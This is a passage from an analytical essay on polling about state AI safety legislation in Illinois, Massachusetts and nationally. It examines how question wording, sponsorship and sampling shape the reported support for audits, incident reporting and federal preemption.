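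The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with sensitive parts removed. The auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own plan, but does not have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists two other differences from the California and New York laws: stronger internal procedures for employees to report concerns, and a ban on local AI regulation, which prevents cities such as Chicago from writing their own rules for frontier models.

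The audits drew the most resistance. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, said no American company had the accreditation to audit frontier models. Wisor replied that there are ways to audit the companies. The law requires auditors to show competence but does not set up a system for accrediting them, so Kudon's objection could still matter in 2028.

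SB 315 leaves liability unchanged and states that it does not limit anyone's rights under existing law. The 150 families could still bring their negligence claim, and the company might also owe a fine if it had broken its own plan. A first fine would be at most $1 million, compared with claims of $750 million, which helps explain why a liability exemption would be worth so much to a developer.

SB 3261 also included protections for children, such as making developers liable if their models cause a child severe emotional distress or injury. The duties in SB 315, the final law, do not include these protections, so it offers less than the earlier bill to Illinois voters who worry more about what chatbots tell their children than about nerve agents.

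### Did polling influence legislators?

The exemption failed and a law on catastrophic risk passed, which matches what the polls found. Transformer comes closest to linking the polls to this outcome, reporting that politicians were "seizing upon those voter sentiments" to make AI a larger issue in the state. But it names no politician who did so because of a poll, and neither its later reports nor Munis's article mentions a legislator who changed position after seeing one.

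The timing doesn't support the claim either. Wisor's group had commissioned its poll by February, and legislators had already introduced both bills by then. The Senate extended SB 3444's deadline twice more after WIRED published the 90% figure, but such extensions are often routine, so they don't prove that senators ignored the poll.

There are also simpler explanations. Wisor himself told WIRED that the exemption had little chance because Illinois has a reputation for regulating technology aggressively. By the time SB 3444 stalled, Anthropic had opposed it and OpenAI had disowned its main provision. Both companies and AI safety groups supported SB 315, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported, although Kudon's group and other trade associations opposed it. House members could therefore see, without a poll, that voting for SB 315 was safe.

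Election results may have mattered more than any survey. Before the March primaries, a political committee funded by Meta spent more than $560,000 supporting four candidates for the state legislature, and only one won. Transformer suggests that Illinois voters may care enough about AI to make such spending less effective. Four races are too few to show that, especially as the losing candidates may already have been behind before the committee spent anything. But some rivals attacked the technology industry's spending, and some candidates tried to distance themselves from its donations, so at least a few Illinois politicians thought voters would mind.

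## Massachusetts 2026: one poll for an AI company, another for a campaign group

Two organizations with a stake in AI law polled Massachusetts voters in early summer 2026. Anthropic, which had just opposed the liability exemption in Illinois, paid for a statewide poll on safety rules before the Massachusetts legislature. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher rules on large technology companies, paid for a poll in one congressional district because it wanted to stop a bill in Congress that would override some state laws. In each poll, a majority of respondents supported the sponsor's position.

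The MassINC Polling Group, a nonpartisan firm in Boston, interviewed 1,264 registered voters for Anthropic from June 23 to July 1. It found that 75% supported the proposed rules and 13% opposed them. The firm's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) lists every question in order, so readers can see what respondents were asked before the question about the rules.

### From job losses to chemical weapons

Before the interview turned to catastrophes, 65% of voters said they were more concerned about AI's dangers than excited by its potential, and 16% said they were more excited. MassINC then asked the concerned group to say in their own words what worried them most. Job losses and the economy came first at 32%, followed by misinformation and overreliance on AI at 16% each.

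Few voters mentioned catastrophic risks. About 15% of the concerned group mentioned misuse or abuse of power, a category that includes AI taking over, and 8% gave answers in a category that includes threats to humanity. These groups may overlap, so together they make up at most 15% of all voters, and some of those voters presumably meant something well short of a catastrophe.

The next questions offered a choice between regulation and an alternative. Asked who should be responsible for safety, 59% wanted government to oversee AI companies, 23% wanted the companies to ensure the safety of their own models, and 18% didn't know. The wording was a little unfair to both sides. The first option described companies "deploying models that create serious risks", which takes the risks for granted, and the second ended with "without government interference". Still, respondents had a real alternative,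 as they did in TechEquity's California survey. On another question, 78% were more concerned that AI without safety rules could create serious risks, while 11% were more concerned that rules would slow useful innovation.

MassINC then asked how likely it was that, without regulations and legal safeguards, AI systems "could create serious risks". The examples were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms, large cyberattacks and other events causing widespread harm. Of the respondents, 47% answered "very likely" and 35% "somewhat likely", which add up to the 82% in the press release. The question was easy to agree with because it was about whether AI could create serious risks, a much weaker claim than that a disaster will happen. A respondent who expected cyberattacks but thought AI-designed weapons far-fetched could also reasonably answer "very likely".

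Just before the main question, 81% of respondents said they had heard not very much or nothing at all about Massachusetts lawmakers' efforts to write AI safety rules, and 2% had heard a great deal. The main question began "Based on what you know" and described a proposal that would require the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the attorney general, with penalties for not complying. It repeated most of the examples of catastrophe and added a threshold of $1 billion in damage. Of the respondents, 51% were strongly in favour, 24% somewhat in favour, 13% opposed and 12% unsure.

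This is a better summary of a bill than the one SB 1047's supporters used in California in 2024, because it mentions penalties and makes clear that only the largest companies are covered. But it has the same main weakness. Respondents heard no argument against the proposal and had just answered a question connecting a lack of regulation with weapons of mass destruction. In California, support was 15 points lower in the poll that gave both sides' arguments. A balanced question might have lowered support in Massachusetts by a similar amount, but the proposal would probably have kept its majority because half of voters were strongly in favour.

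A follow-up question mentioned that New York and California had adopted rules on safety plans and incident reports, and asked about similar requirements in Massachusetts. Support was slightly higher, at 79%. The example of other states may have reassured some people, but this version also left out penalties, which could also explain the difference.

### The nine provisions

MassINC next asked about nine requirements, varying the order between respondents so that no requirement always came first. The totals below come from the firm's summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks* (2026). Two of them differ by a point from the sum of the rounded answers.

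| Big AI companies would have to | Strongly support | Total support |
|---|---|---|
| Report within a day any urgent problem that could soon cause deaths or serious injuries | 79% | 90% |
| Protect employees who report serious safety problems from retaliation | 74% | 88% |
| Update their safety plan at least once a year | 68% | 87% |
| Tell the attorney general about serious safety problems within 15 days | 68% | 86% |
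| Publicly explain how they handle major risks | 66% | 86% |
| Publicly explain any major change to their safety plan | 64% | 85% |
| Check whether safety steps are working | 70% | 85% |
| Regularly check whether their systems could cause very serious harm | 70% | 84% |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation of the state's AI safety laws | 56% | 77% |

GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, reported that average support for the nine provisions across all respondents was 56%, which is impossible if the least popular provision had 77%. *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, a set of slides presented by the firm's president, Steve Koczela (2026), gives 56% as the average share of *Republicans* who *strongly* supported each provision. Among all voters, strong support averaged 68%, and average total support works out at 85%. The mistake is understandable, because the slide describes the Republican figure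 as "average support" and leaves out the word "strongly".

The same slide puts average strong support at 75% among Democrats and 71% among independents. These figures are consistent with the total. Democrats made up 55% of the weighted sample, Republicans 31% and independents 11%, so the average is

(0.55 × 75 + 0.31 × 56 + 0.11 × 71) / 0.97 = 68.5

where 0.97 allows for the 3% who gave no party. Beacon's racial figures for the RAISE Act failed this kind of check.

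Fines were the least popular provision, with 11% opposed and 12% unsure. Opponents may have thought the fine too harsh or too small. When MassINC conducted its poll, the bill before lawmakers covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. For the smallest of these developers, a $1 million fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue.

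Asked who should mainly enforce the rules, 39% of voters chose a separate state agency or commission, 33% the attorney general and 13% the companies themselves. The six-point gap between the first two is about the same size as its margin of error, so the poll shows no clear preference between them. A new agency had been the least popular part of SB 1047, but MassINC only asked people to pick an enforcer, not whether the state needed a new agency.

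Voters were much less keen on spending money on the industry. The proposal included an innovation fund for AI companies, research and partnerships. 50% supported the fund and 31% opposed it, close to the 45% support for California's public computing cluster. The fund result is in the toplines but not in the press release, the one-page summary or the slides.

### The sample and its sponsor

MassINC's published margin of error is ±3.7 points. A simple random sample of the same size, 1,264 voters, would have a margin of ±2.76 points. The design effect is therefore (3.7/2.76)², or about 1.8, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 700 voters.

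Part of that loss was deliberate, because MassINC interviewed at least 150 Black, 150 Latino and 150 Asian American and Pacific Islander (AAPI) voters, more than it needed for the statewide result. AAPI voters were 5% of the weighted sample, so 150 of them counted as only about 63 people. The extra interviews cut the margin of error for AAPI voters from about ±12 points to ±8, before any other weighting. If each group had exactly 150 people, these interviews would account for a design effect of only about 1.1. Most of the rest of the loss must come from corrections for characteristics such as age, education and party.

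None of this puts the 62-point lead in doubt. The firm did much more than Beacon had done in New York. It drew its sample from the state's voter file, contacted people by telephone, text message and online, included the design effect in its margin of error, and named Anthropic as the sponsor.

Anthropic, however, wanted rules of this kind. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the company advocates stricter state laws while there is no federal standard. The rules would bind Anthropic too, which makes its lobbying unusual but not necessarily selfless. A company that already publishes safety plans has less to change than a competitor that doesn't, and it gains if competitors have to do the same work. Anthropic could equally be lobbying because it thinks the risks are serious. Its position has moved since 2024, when it lobbied against SB 1047's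 penalties for safety failures that had not yet hurt anyone. The Massachusetts proposal had such penalties, though far smaller ones.

The sponsor's interest shows mostly in what the poll left out. Respondents heard only one of the industry's objections, that rules might slow innovation. MassINC did not ask how important AI was compared with housing or health care, or whether a candidate's position on it would affect anyone's vote. The poll is good evidence that Massachusetts voters like these rules when a pollster describes them, but its only evidence of how much they care about the subject is that hardly any of them had been following it.

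MassINC's *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also sponsored the event where the firm released the results. One of the panelists, the philosopher John Basl of Northeastern University, told GBH that the poll probably underestimated people's worries because its questions focused on "big one-shot risks". He had in mind less visible risks, such as a doctor's or lawyer's use of AI. Respondents' open-ended answers support his view.

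### A stricter bill than the one in the poll

The rules MassINC tested resemble the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), a bill by Senator Barry Finegold that a committee approved in October 2025. In Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025), the committee's chair described it as modeled on the law Newsom had just signed. Senate Democrats published new AI proposals on July 16, two weeks after the interviews ended. Agency Checklists (2026) reported that the polling firm had planned to release its results on July 8 but moved the event to July 20. The results came out in the week of the Senate debate, and GBH presented the 75% as support for regulations that would create a commission, although the question had not mentioned one.

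The bill the Senate passed that week went further than the rules in the poll. As Ryan describes it, outside organizations would evaluate the catastrophic risks of leading companies' frontier models at least once every 120 days, which no other state requires. Regardless of the developer's own safety plan, they would judge whether a model could contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. A separate yearly review would check compliance, much as in Illinois.

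AI companies disagreed about these evaluations. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audits to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI argued that the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and wanted states to follow Illinois. This is a serious objection, because a new model might find security flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The length of any delay would depend on whether a developer must wait for an evaluation before each release or can have evaluations done on a fixed schedule.

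Nobody appears to have asked Massachusetts voters about any of this. The closest item in Anthropic's poll, which had 84% support, would require companies to check regularly for very serious harm themselves. In Demand Progress's national poll, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, so outside evaluation would probably be popular too, though support might fall once people heard OpenAI's argument.

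The Senate vote is weak evidence of what legislators thought of the AI rules, because senators attached the rules to a $575 million economic development bill that they could have supported for other reasons. The bill also changed a tax rebate law that voters had approved, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a Senate press release, also lists two-family zoning and safety rules for electric scooters.

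The House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree, and Healey had not included the AI rules in her own version. The bill went to a conference committee, a small group from both chambers that negotiates a final text. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic supported the bill's AI provisions and OpenAI objected to them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The legislature's new rules allowed votes on such bills after the old deadline of July 31. On November 17, *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that 13 bills were still in negotiation and that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect all of them to pass. Any that fail to reach Healey by January 5, 2027 will expire. The AI rules had apparently not become law by early December.

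### Waiting for Washington

In the MassINC poll, 70% of Massachusetts voters wanted the state to take a leading role on AI safety rules, and 15% wanted it to wait for other states. When the alternative was to wait for the federal government, 66% wanted the state to lead and 21% wanted it to wait. MassINC asked that 21% what should happen if the federal government did nothing, and 43% of them wanted state rules. Altogether, about 75% of voters would want Massachusetts to have its own rules if Congress failed to act, and 10% would not.

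DHM Research had asked Californians a similar question three months earlier and found them almost evenly divided, but DHM mentioned the danger of a patchwork of state laws. The only alternative MassINC offered was to wait, which has little appeal when the subject is safety. Neither poll shows what people think of preemption, since someone who wants the state to act now may also want a national law later.

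Preemption had already failed once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and was leading a coalition against the ban, polled 1,022 voters nationwide with Echelon Insights, a firm founded by Republican pollsters. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that 59% opposed the ban. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, although their party had written the bill.

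The press release gave more prominence to the 81% in the same poll who agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Among Republicans, 78% agreed. Opposition to the ban was thus 22 points higher overall, and 28 points higher among Republicans, when the pollster supplied a reason to dislike it and asked only for agreement, so the 59% is the better measure. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025.

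A year later, a new proposal combined preemption with federal rules. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill.

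The sponsors' case for a single national rule is stronger than the case for the 2025 ban, which offered no federal protection in exchange. Most states have no law on frontier models, and a federal law would protect people there too. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers everywhere would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire federally licensed organizations to continually assess how well they control catastrophic risks. The federal center that oversees this work would be authorized to spend $100 million a year, up from its current $15 million. State attorneys general could enforce the rules alongside the federal government, so a reluctant administration could not just ignore them. Developers would have one set of requirements, and Congress would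 have to revisit the subject when preemption expired.

Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, was among the bill's opponents and said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". AI can also change a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in the first year might be unable to respond if the remedy involved regulating how companies develop their models.

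### Would the bill "weaken" state laws?

The Tech Oversight Project had commissioned polls in both sponsors' districts from Public Policy Polling, a firm that works mostly for Democrats. The project announced the Massachusetts results on June 1 and both sets on June 4, in *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

| | Massachusetts's 3rd district (Trahan, Democrat) | California's 23rd district (Obernolte, Republican) |
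|---|---|---|
| Interviews, 2026 | May 19–20 | May 14–15 |
| Likely voters | 637 | 866 |
| Published margin of error | ±3.9 | ±3.3 |
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 63% | 56% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported that | 58% | 43% |
| Opposed weakening chatbot laws | 71% | 58% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported that | 66% | 53% |

Both margins of error match the formula for a simple random sample, so they don't account for weighting. With a design effect like MassINC's, they would be about ±5.2 and ±4.5 points.

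The bigger problem is the word "weaken", which the campaign uses throughout its account of the results. If the questions also used it, respondents were saying whether they wanted less protection from catastrophes, and it is surprising that more of them weren't opposed. They could not have been judging the bill itself, because they were interviewed at least two weeks before the sponsors published a draft.

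Whether "weaken" is accurate depends on the law. This table follows the explanation from Trahan's office, except for inferences and noted disputes.

| State law | Under the June draft | Weaker? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | national rules replace them and add outside audits and assessments | stricter duties, but states could not add to them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | national rules keep the audits and add assessments | probably not, with the same loss of state power |
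| Massachusetts's proposed rules | probably blocked if they became law | partly, since national assessments would do a similar job |
| California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | blocked, with transparency rules only for frontier developers | yes |
| California's SB 942, on watermarking AI content | partly replaced by voluntary standards | yes |
| Chatbot safety laws | preserved if they regulate use, not development | disputed |

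So the word is least accurate for laws on catastrophic risk, the subject of the campaign's headline finding. The finding is also odd in Massachusetts because the press release refers to "existing laws governing catastrophic risk", and the state had no such law for frontier models in May 2026. A voter in Trahan's district who opposed weakening such laws was defending those of other states or, more likely, the general idea of having them.

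The campaign has a better argument on chatbots. It worried that companies would persuade a court to strike down a child safety law by calling it a regulation of model development. The sponsors had already responded to this concern in their draft, which preserves state laws on the deployment and use of AI, as well as ordinary injury claims. But a rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm might require a company to train its model differently, and a judge would then have to decide whether the rule regulated the model's development or its use.

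On July 23, the day the Massachusetts Senate finished debating its own rules, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the draft. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought it better than the draft but in need of major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The district polls are even weaker evidence about this bill than about the draft.

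### What two districts can show about party

Majorities in both a Republican seat and a Democratic one opposed weakening the laws, and the majority in the Republican seat was only seven points smaller. This doesn't necessarily mean the parties agree, because each district contains many voters from the other party.

Suppose Democrats make up 60% of voters in Trahan's district and 40% in Obernolte's, Republicans make up the rest, and each party's voters think the same way in both places. Moving from one district to the other then replaces only a fifth of the electorate. For that to change the result by seven points, the gap between the parties must be 7/0.2, or 35 points. In this example 77% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans would oppose weakening the laws:

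- Trahan's district: 0.6 × 77 + 0.4 × 42 = 63%
- Obernolte's district: 0.4 × 77 + 0.6 × 42 = 56%

The calculation also magnifies sampling error. The margin of error on the seven-point difference is at least ±5 points, so the gap between the parties could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 points. Still, on the same assumption about Obernolte's district, some Republicans there must have been opposed. Even if every Democrat was opposed, about a quarter of Republicans would have had to join them for opposition to reach 56%.

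The two districts differed more over candidates. In Trahan's, 58% said they would be less likely to back someone who supported weakening catastrophic-risk laws, compared with 43% in Obernolte's. These answers predict votes as poorly as the "more likely" answers in New York, but a 15-point difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps Republicans who disliked weakening the laws were less willing to hold it against a candidate when their own congressman was promoting it. The campaign also brought party loyalty directly into its Massachusetts poll, where 51% had serious concerns about Trahan backing policies supported by technology executives who had funded Donald Trump's campaign and his White House ballroom. If that question came before the others, it would have given Democrats another reason to object.

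Polls that report Republicans separately are better evidence. Echelon found that Republicans opposed the ten-year ban by 19 points. In MassINC's poll, strong support among Massachusetts Republicans averaged 56% across the nine provisions. But neither pollster asked Republicans about Trahan and Obernolte's proposal to give up state laws in return for stricter national ones.

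## How deep-blue states compare with the rest of the country

Most Americans, including most Republicans, want more regulation of AI. A large majority for an AI bill in California or Massachusetts may therefore reflect national opinion more than views particular to Democratic states.

The best national benchmark is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adult citizens (margin of error ±3.5 points). The research company SSRS interviewed them between February 17 and March 20, 2026. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The question offered a middle option, and the center was not campaigning for a bill. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little".

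A later poll found almost the same total but a smaller gap between the parties. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reported in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Democrats (74%) and Republicans (61%) were 13 points apart, compared with 24 in the Annenberg survey. Annenberg asked about what the government had done so far, so Democrats may have been judging the Trump administration when they answered.

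Party gaps are just as unstable on the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adates conducted from September 24 to 28 by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute. In it, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a 22-point gap. About four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found a gap of only five points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly". The parties may have moved apart over the summer, or the two samples may differ. Neither question was about regulation, and people can think AI is moving too fast without believing that a government could slow it down.

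General unease about AI is also national. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and each found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. According to the Pew Research Center (2025), the Democratic share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, leaving the parties about level. Republicans were therefore more worried than Democrats in 2023, so voters in deep-blue states were probably less worried about AI than the rest of the country that year.

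### Where the questions match

Pollsters have rarely asked the same question in one state and nationwide. The closest match on a safety bill comes from SB 1047's sponsors, who polled Californians and the whole country using nearly the same description of the bill. They found 77% support in California and 78% nationally.

The table adds six looser matches.

| Question | State | Country |
|---|---|---|
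| Support SB 1047, as its sponsors described it | 77%, California, May 2024 | 78%, September 2024 |
| Federal government should lead on AI policy | 51%, California, August 2024 | 52%, February–March 2026 |
| Lack trust or confidence in federal government on AI | 64%, California, April–May 2025 | 67%, February 2026 |
| Worried about losing own job or hours because of AI | 32%, California, October 2025 | 41%, February–March 2026 |
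| More concerned than excited, among those who chose one | 80%, Massachusetts, June–July 2026 | 85%, June 2026 |
| Oppose a data center nearby, winter | 47%, California, February 2026 | 49%, February–March 2026 |
| Oppose a data center nearby, summer | 77%, California, June–July 2026 | 67%, June 2026 |

The national figures on federal leadership and jobs, and the winter figure on data centers, come from the Annenberg survey. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% lacked confidence in the federal government. The summer figure on data centers comes from Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

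The state figure is clearly higher than the national one only in the last row, which is about data centers rather than frontier models. In the other rows, it is about the same or lower. California workers seem to have been less worried about their jobs than workers elsewhere, although PPIC interviewed them several months before Annenberg's survey, during a period when AI was often in the news.

Answer options can easily create an apparent difference between places, as the Massachusetts row shows. MassINC found 65% more concerned than excited and 16% more excited. Pew's national figures, from almost the same week, were 52% and 9%, which makes Massachusetts look 13 points more worried, but 37% of Pew's respondents took a middle answer. Among people who chose a side, 80% were more concerned in Massachusetts (65 out of 81) and 85% nationally (52 out of 61). These figures show no sign of extra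 worry in Massachusetts, but they don't show that it is calmer than the country, because people in the middle might have split differently if pushed.

Other comparisons would be misleading. Beacon's 84% support for the RAISE Act is not comparable to Annenberg's 65%, because Beacon described a particular bill favourably, while Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record. The 75% in Massachusetts has the same problem. In New York, the closest comparison is on views of AI in general. Siena found residents almost evenly split on AI's pros and cons in March 2026. In a national Quinnipiac poll that month, one of Roser's five, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

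### Fifty states in one survey

A single survey that covers every state avoids most of these problems. The Civic Health and Institutions Project, a group of researchers at several universities, surveyed nearly 21,000 people online between April 10 and June 5, 2025. According to the Shorenstein Center's *CHIP50 Report #116* (2025), more people in every state worried about too little AI regulation than too much. More than a third of respondents were unsure.

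States' concerns about regulation did not divide along party lines. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that concern about too little oversight was strongest in Republican Missouri and Democratic Washington, while concern about government overreach was strongest in Democratic New York and Republican Tennessee.

New York's position near one end of the ranking is weak evidence of what New Yorkers think. The survey averaged 420 respondents per state, which gives a margin of error of about ±4.8 points before weighting. With 50 such results, some states will rank at the top or bottom partly by chance. The questions were also about federal regulation, so a New Yorker who feared overreach in 2025 may have been thinking of the Trump administration, not the state legislature. The lack of a red-blue pattern is more reliable because it is based on all 50 states.

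AIPI's polling in competitive states fits that pattern. In February 2026 it surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, including Alaska, Iowa and Ohio, which Trump won in 2024. AIPI's *New Polling* reports that 81% preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models and 6% preferred no regulation. The question offered a stark choice, much like TechEquity's question in California.

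### A liability shield that voters liked

In Illinois, 90% reportedly opposed exempting AI companies from liability, the most lopsided state result. AIPI had already asked voters about something closer to the conditional exemption in SB 3444. In January 2026 it surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts and gave them arguments from both sides.

In AIPI's *Generic Toplines*, 68% of these voters supported holding AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, and 15% opposed this. But 58% also supported a bill that would reduce liability for companies that voluntarily tested their most powerful systems, with 23% opposed. Companies that failed the tests would get no protection and become easier to sue. Support for the bill was almost identical among Democrats (58%) and Republicans (59%).

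This is good evidence that voters much prefer a bill that says AI companies are "protected if" they meet certain conditions to one that says they are "exempt". Illinois being a Democratic state probably doesn't explain the gap between 58% support for the conditional version and at most 10% in Illinois, since Democrats in the swing districts liked the conditional version as much as anyone. But AIPI made its bill easy to like. The opponents' argument was that it could slow American AI development and let China get ahead, which is an odd objection to a bill that protects AI companies. Respondents did not hear the obvious objection, that victims of a disaster might get no compensation. AIPI's bill also had a provision that made careless companies easier to sue, which SB 3444 lacked.

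### Regulating AI or regulating business?

A poll about AI alone can't distinguish between two reasons a Democrat might support an AI safety bill. The person may think AI is unusually dangerous, or may want stricter rules for most industries, including banks and drug companies, and see AI companies as one more case.

Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* allows at least a rough comparison because it has one question about regulating technology companies and one about catastrophic AI risk. Tavern Research interviewed 2,257 likely voters for the poll through web panels on November 24 and 25, 2025, with a published margin of error of ±2.4 points.

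| | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI companies to prioritize safety adequately | 70% | 78% | 75% | 58% |
| Worry that government will not regulate AI enough | 68% | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| Worry that government will not regulate business enough | 44% | 65% | 47% | 25% |

The toplines for the last two rows are easy to misread because they list "not enough" first for AI and "too much" first for business. A reader who compared the first line of each question would wrongly conclude that Republicans were much more eager than Democrats to regulate business.

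Democrats are about as worried about lax regulation of AI as they are about lax regulation of business in general. The two figures differ by six points among Democrats and by 37 points among Republicans. Most Republicans (61%) think government regulates business too much, but most also worry that it will regulate AI too little.

The topline results don't show how many people gave both answers, but they do limit the possible overlap. At least 37% of Republicans must have worried about AI alone, even if all of the 25% who worried about lax regulation of business also worried about AI. Among Democrats, 65% worried about lax regulation of business, so between 6% and 35% worried about AI alone. Sampling error could close the small gap between 35% and 37%, but only if nearly every Democrat who wasn't worried about business regulation was worried about AI.

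High support for an AI bill in a Democratic state is therefore weaker evidence of special concern about AI than the same support in a Republican state. To find out how much of the 75% support in Massachusetts is specific to AI, a pollster would have to ask the same voters about similar rules for another industry. None of the state polls on AI bills appears to include such a comparison.

Democratic and Republican support might also respond differently to a campaign. Many Democrats would still have a reason to support an AI bill if their fear of AI faded. Republican support seems to depend on treating AI as an exception to their usual views on business regulation, so opponents might reduce it by presenting an AI law as ordinary regulation. The Chamber of Commerce tried something like this in California when it described startups taking orders from state bureaucrats.

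The poll has several weaknesses. Demand Progress campaigns for AI regulation, and respondents had answered two questions about technology companies before the one on regulating AI. Roser left opt-in panels, the usual kind of web panel, out of his comparison because they can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample. These problems could shift any figure in the table by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a 37-point difference between two answers from the same Republicans.

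Demand Progress's publicity is less reliable than its table. It announced that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws. According to the toplines, Tavern asked only self-identified Democrats that question, so the 79% can't represent independent voters.

### Distrust of large technology companies

Suspicion of large technology companies is widespread in both parties. In the Demand Progress poll, 78% thought these companies had too much influence over AI policy, including 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. The only other opinion offered was that they did not have enough influence, and 6% chose it.

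The Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) gives a lower figure. Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 voters for the project in December 2025, and 61% said Big Tech had too much influence in Washington. The project also emphasized that 54% thought the Trump administration was too close to these companies, while 26% did not. Answers to a question that names Trump partly reflect what people think of him, and the press release has no party breakdown to help separate that from their views on Big Tech.

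Pollsters not working for campaigns have found similar attitudes. In a Pew survey of 10,133 adults in February 2024, 78% said social media companies had too much power in politics, up from 72% in 2020, with the largest increase among Democrats (Benton Institute's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies*). In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, a record low and down from 32% in 2020. The share with very little or no confidence had risen from 32% to 41% in a year.

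Yet confidence in big business was slightly lower, at 17%, so distrust of technology companies may reflect distrust of large companies in general. Confidence in Congress, which would have to write any national law, was 9%, so people who distrust technology companies do not necessarily trust Congress to regulate them. In the Fox News poll, 52% of registered voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, up from 35% in 2019, while 47% chose big government, down from 58%. Republicans were evenly divided.

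This ambivalence matches what TechEquity and the Berkeley researchers found in California. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and slightly more lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans were. When Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Illinois's outside audits may therefore suit public opinion better than the state agency in the original SB 1047.

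### How much difference would party make?

Democrats support AI regulation somewhat more than Republicans do, and deep-blue states have a larger share of Democrats. The effect on a statewide poll is easy to estimate if the views of Democrats, independents and Republicans don't vary from state to state within each group.

MassINC's weighted sample in Massachusetts was 55% Democratic, 31% Republican and 11% independent. Strong support for the nine provisions in its poll averaged 75%, 56% and 71% in those groups, or 68.5% overall. For the country, assume that 45% of voters are Democrats, 45% are Republicans and 10% are independents. Strong support would then be

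0.45 × 75 + 0.45 × 56 + 0.10 × 71 = 66.1%

so the party mix of Massachusetts adds about 2.4 points. The next table repeats the calculation for three other questions.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Massachusetts mix | Even mix | Gap |
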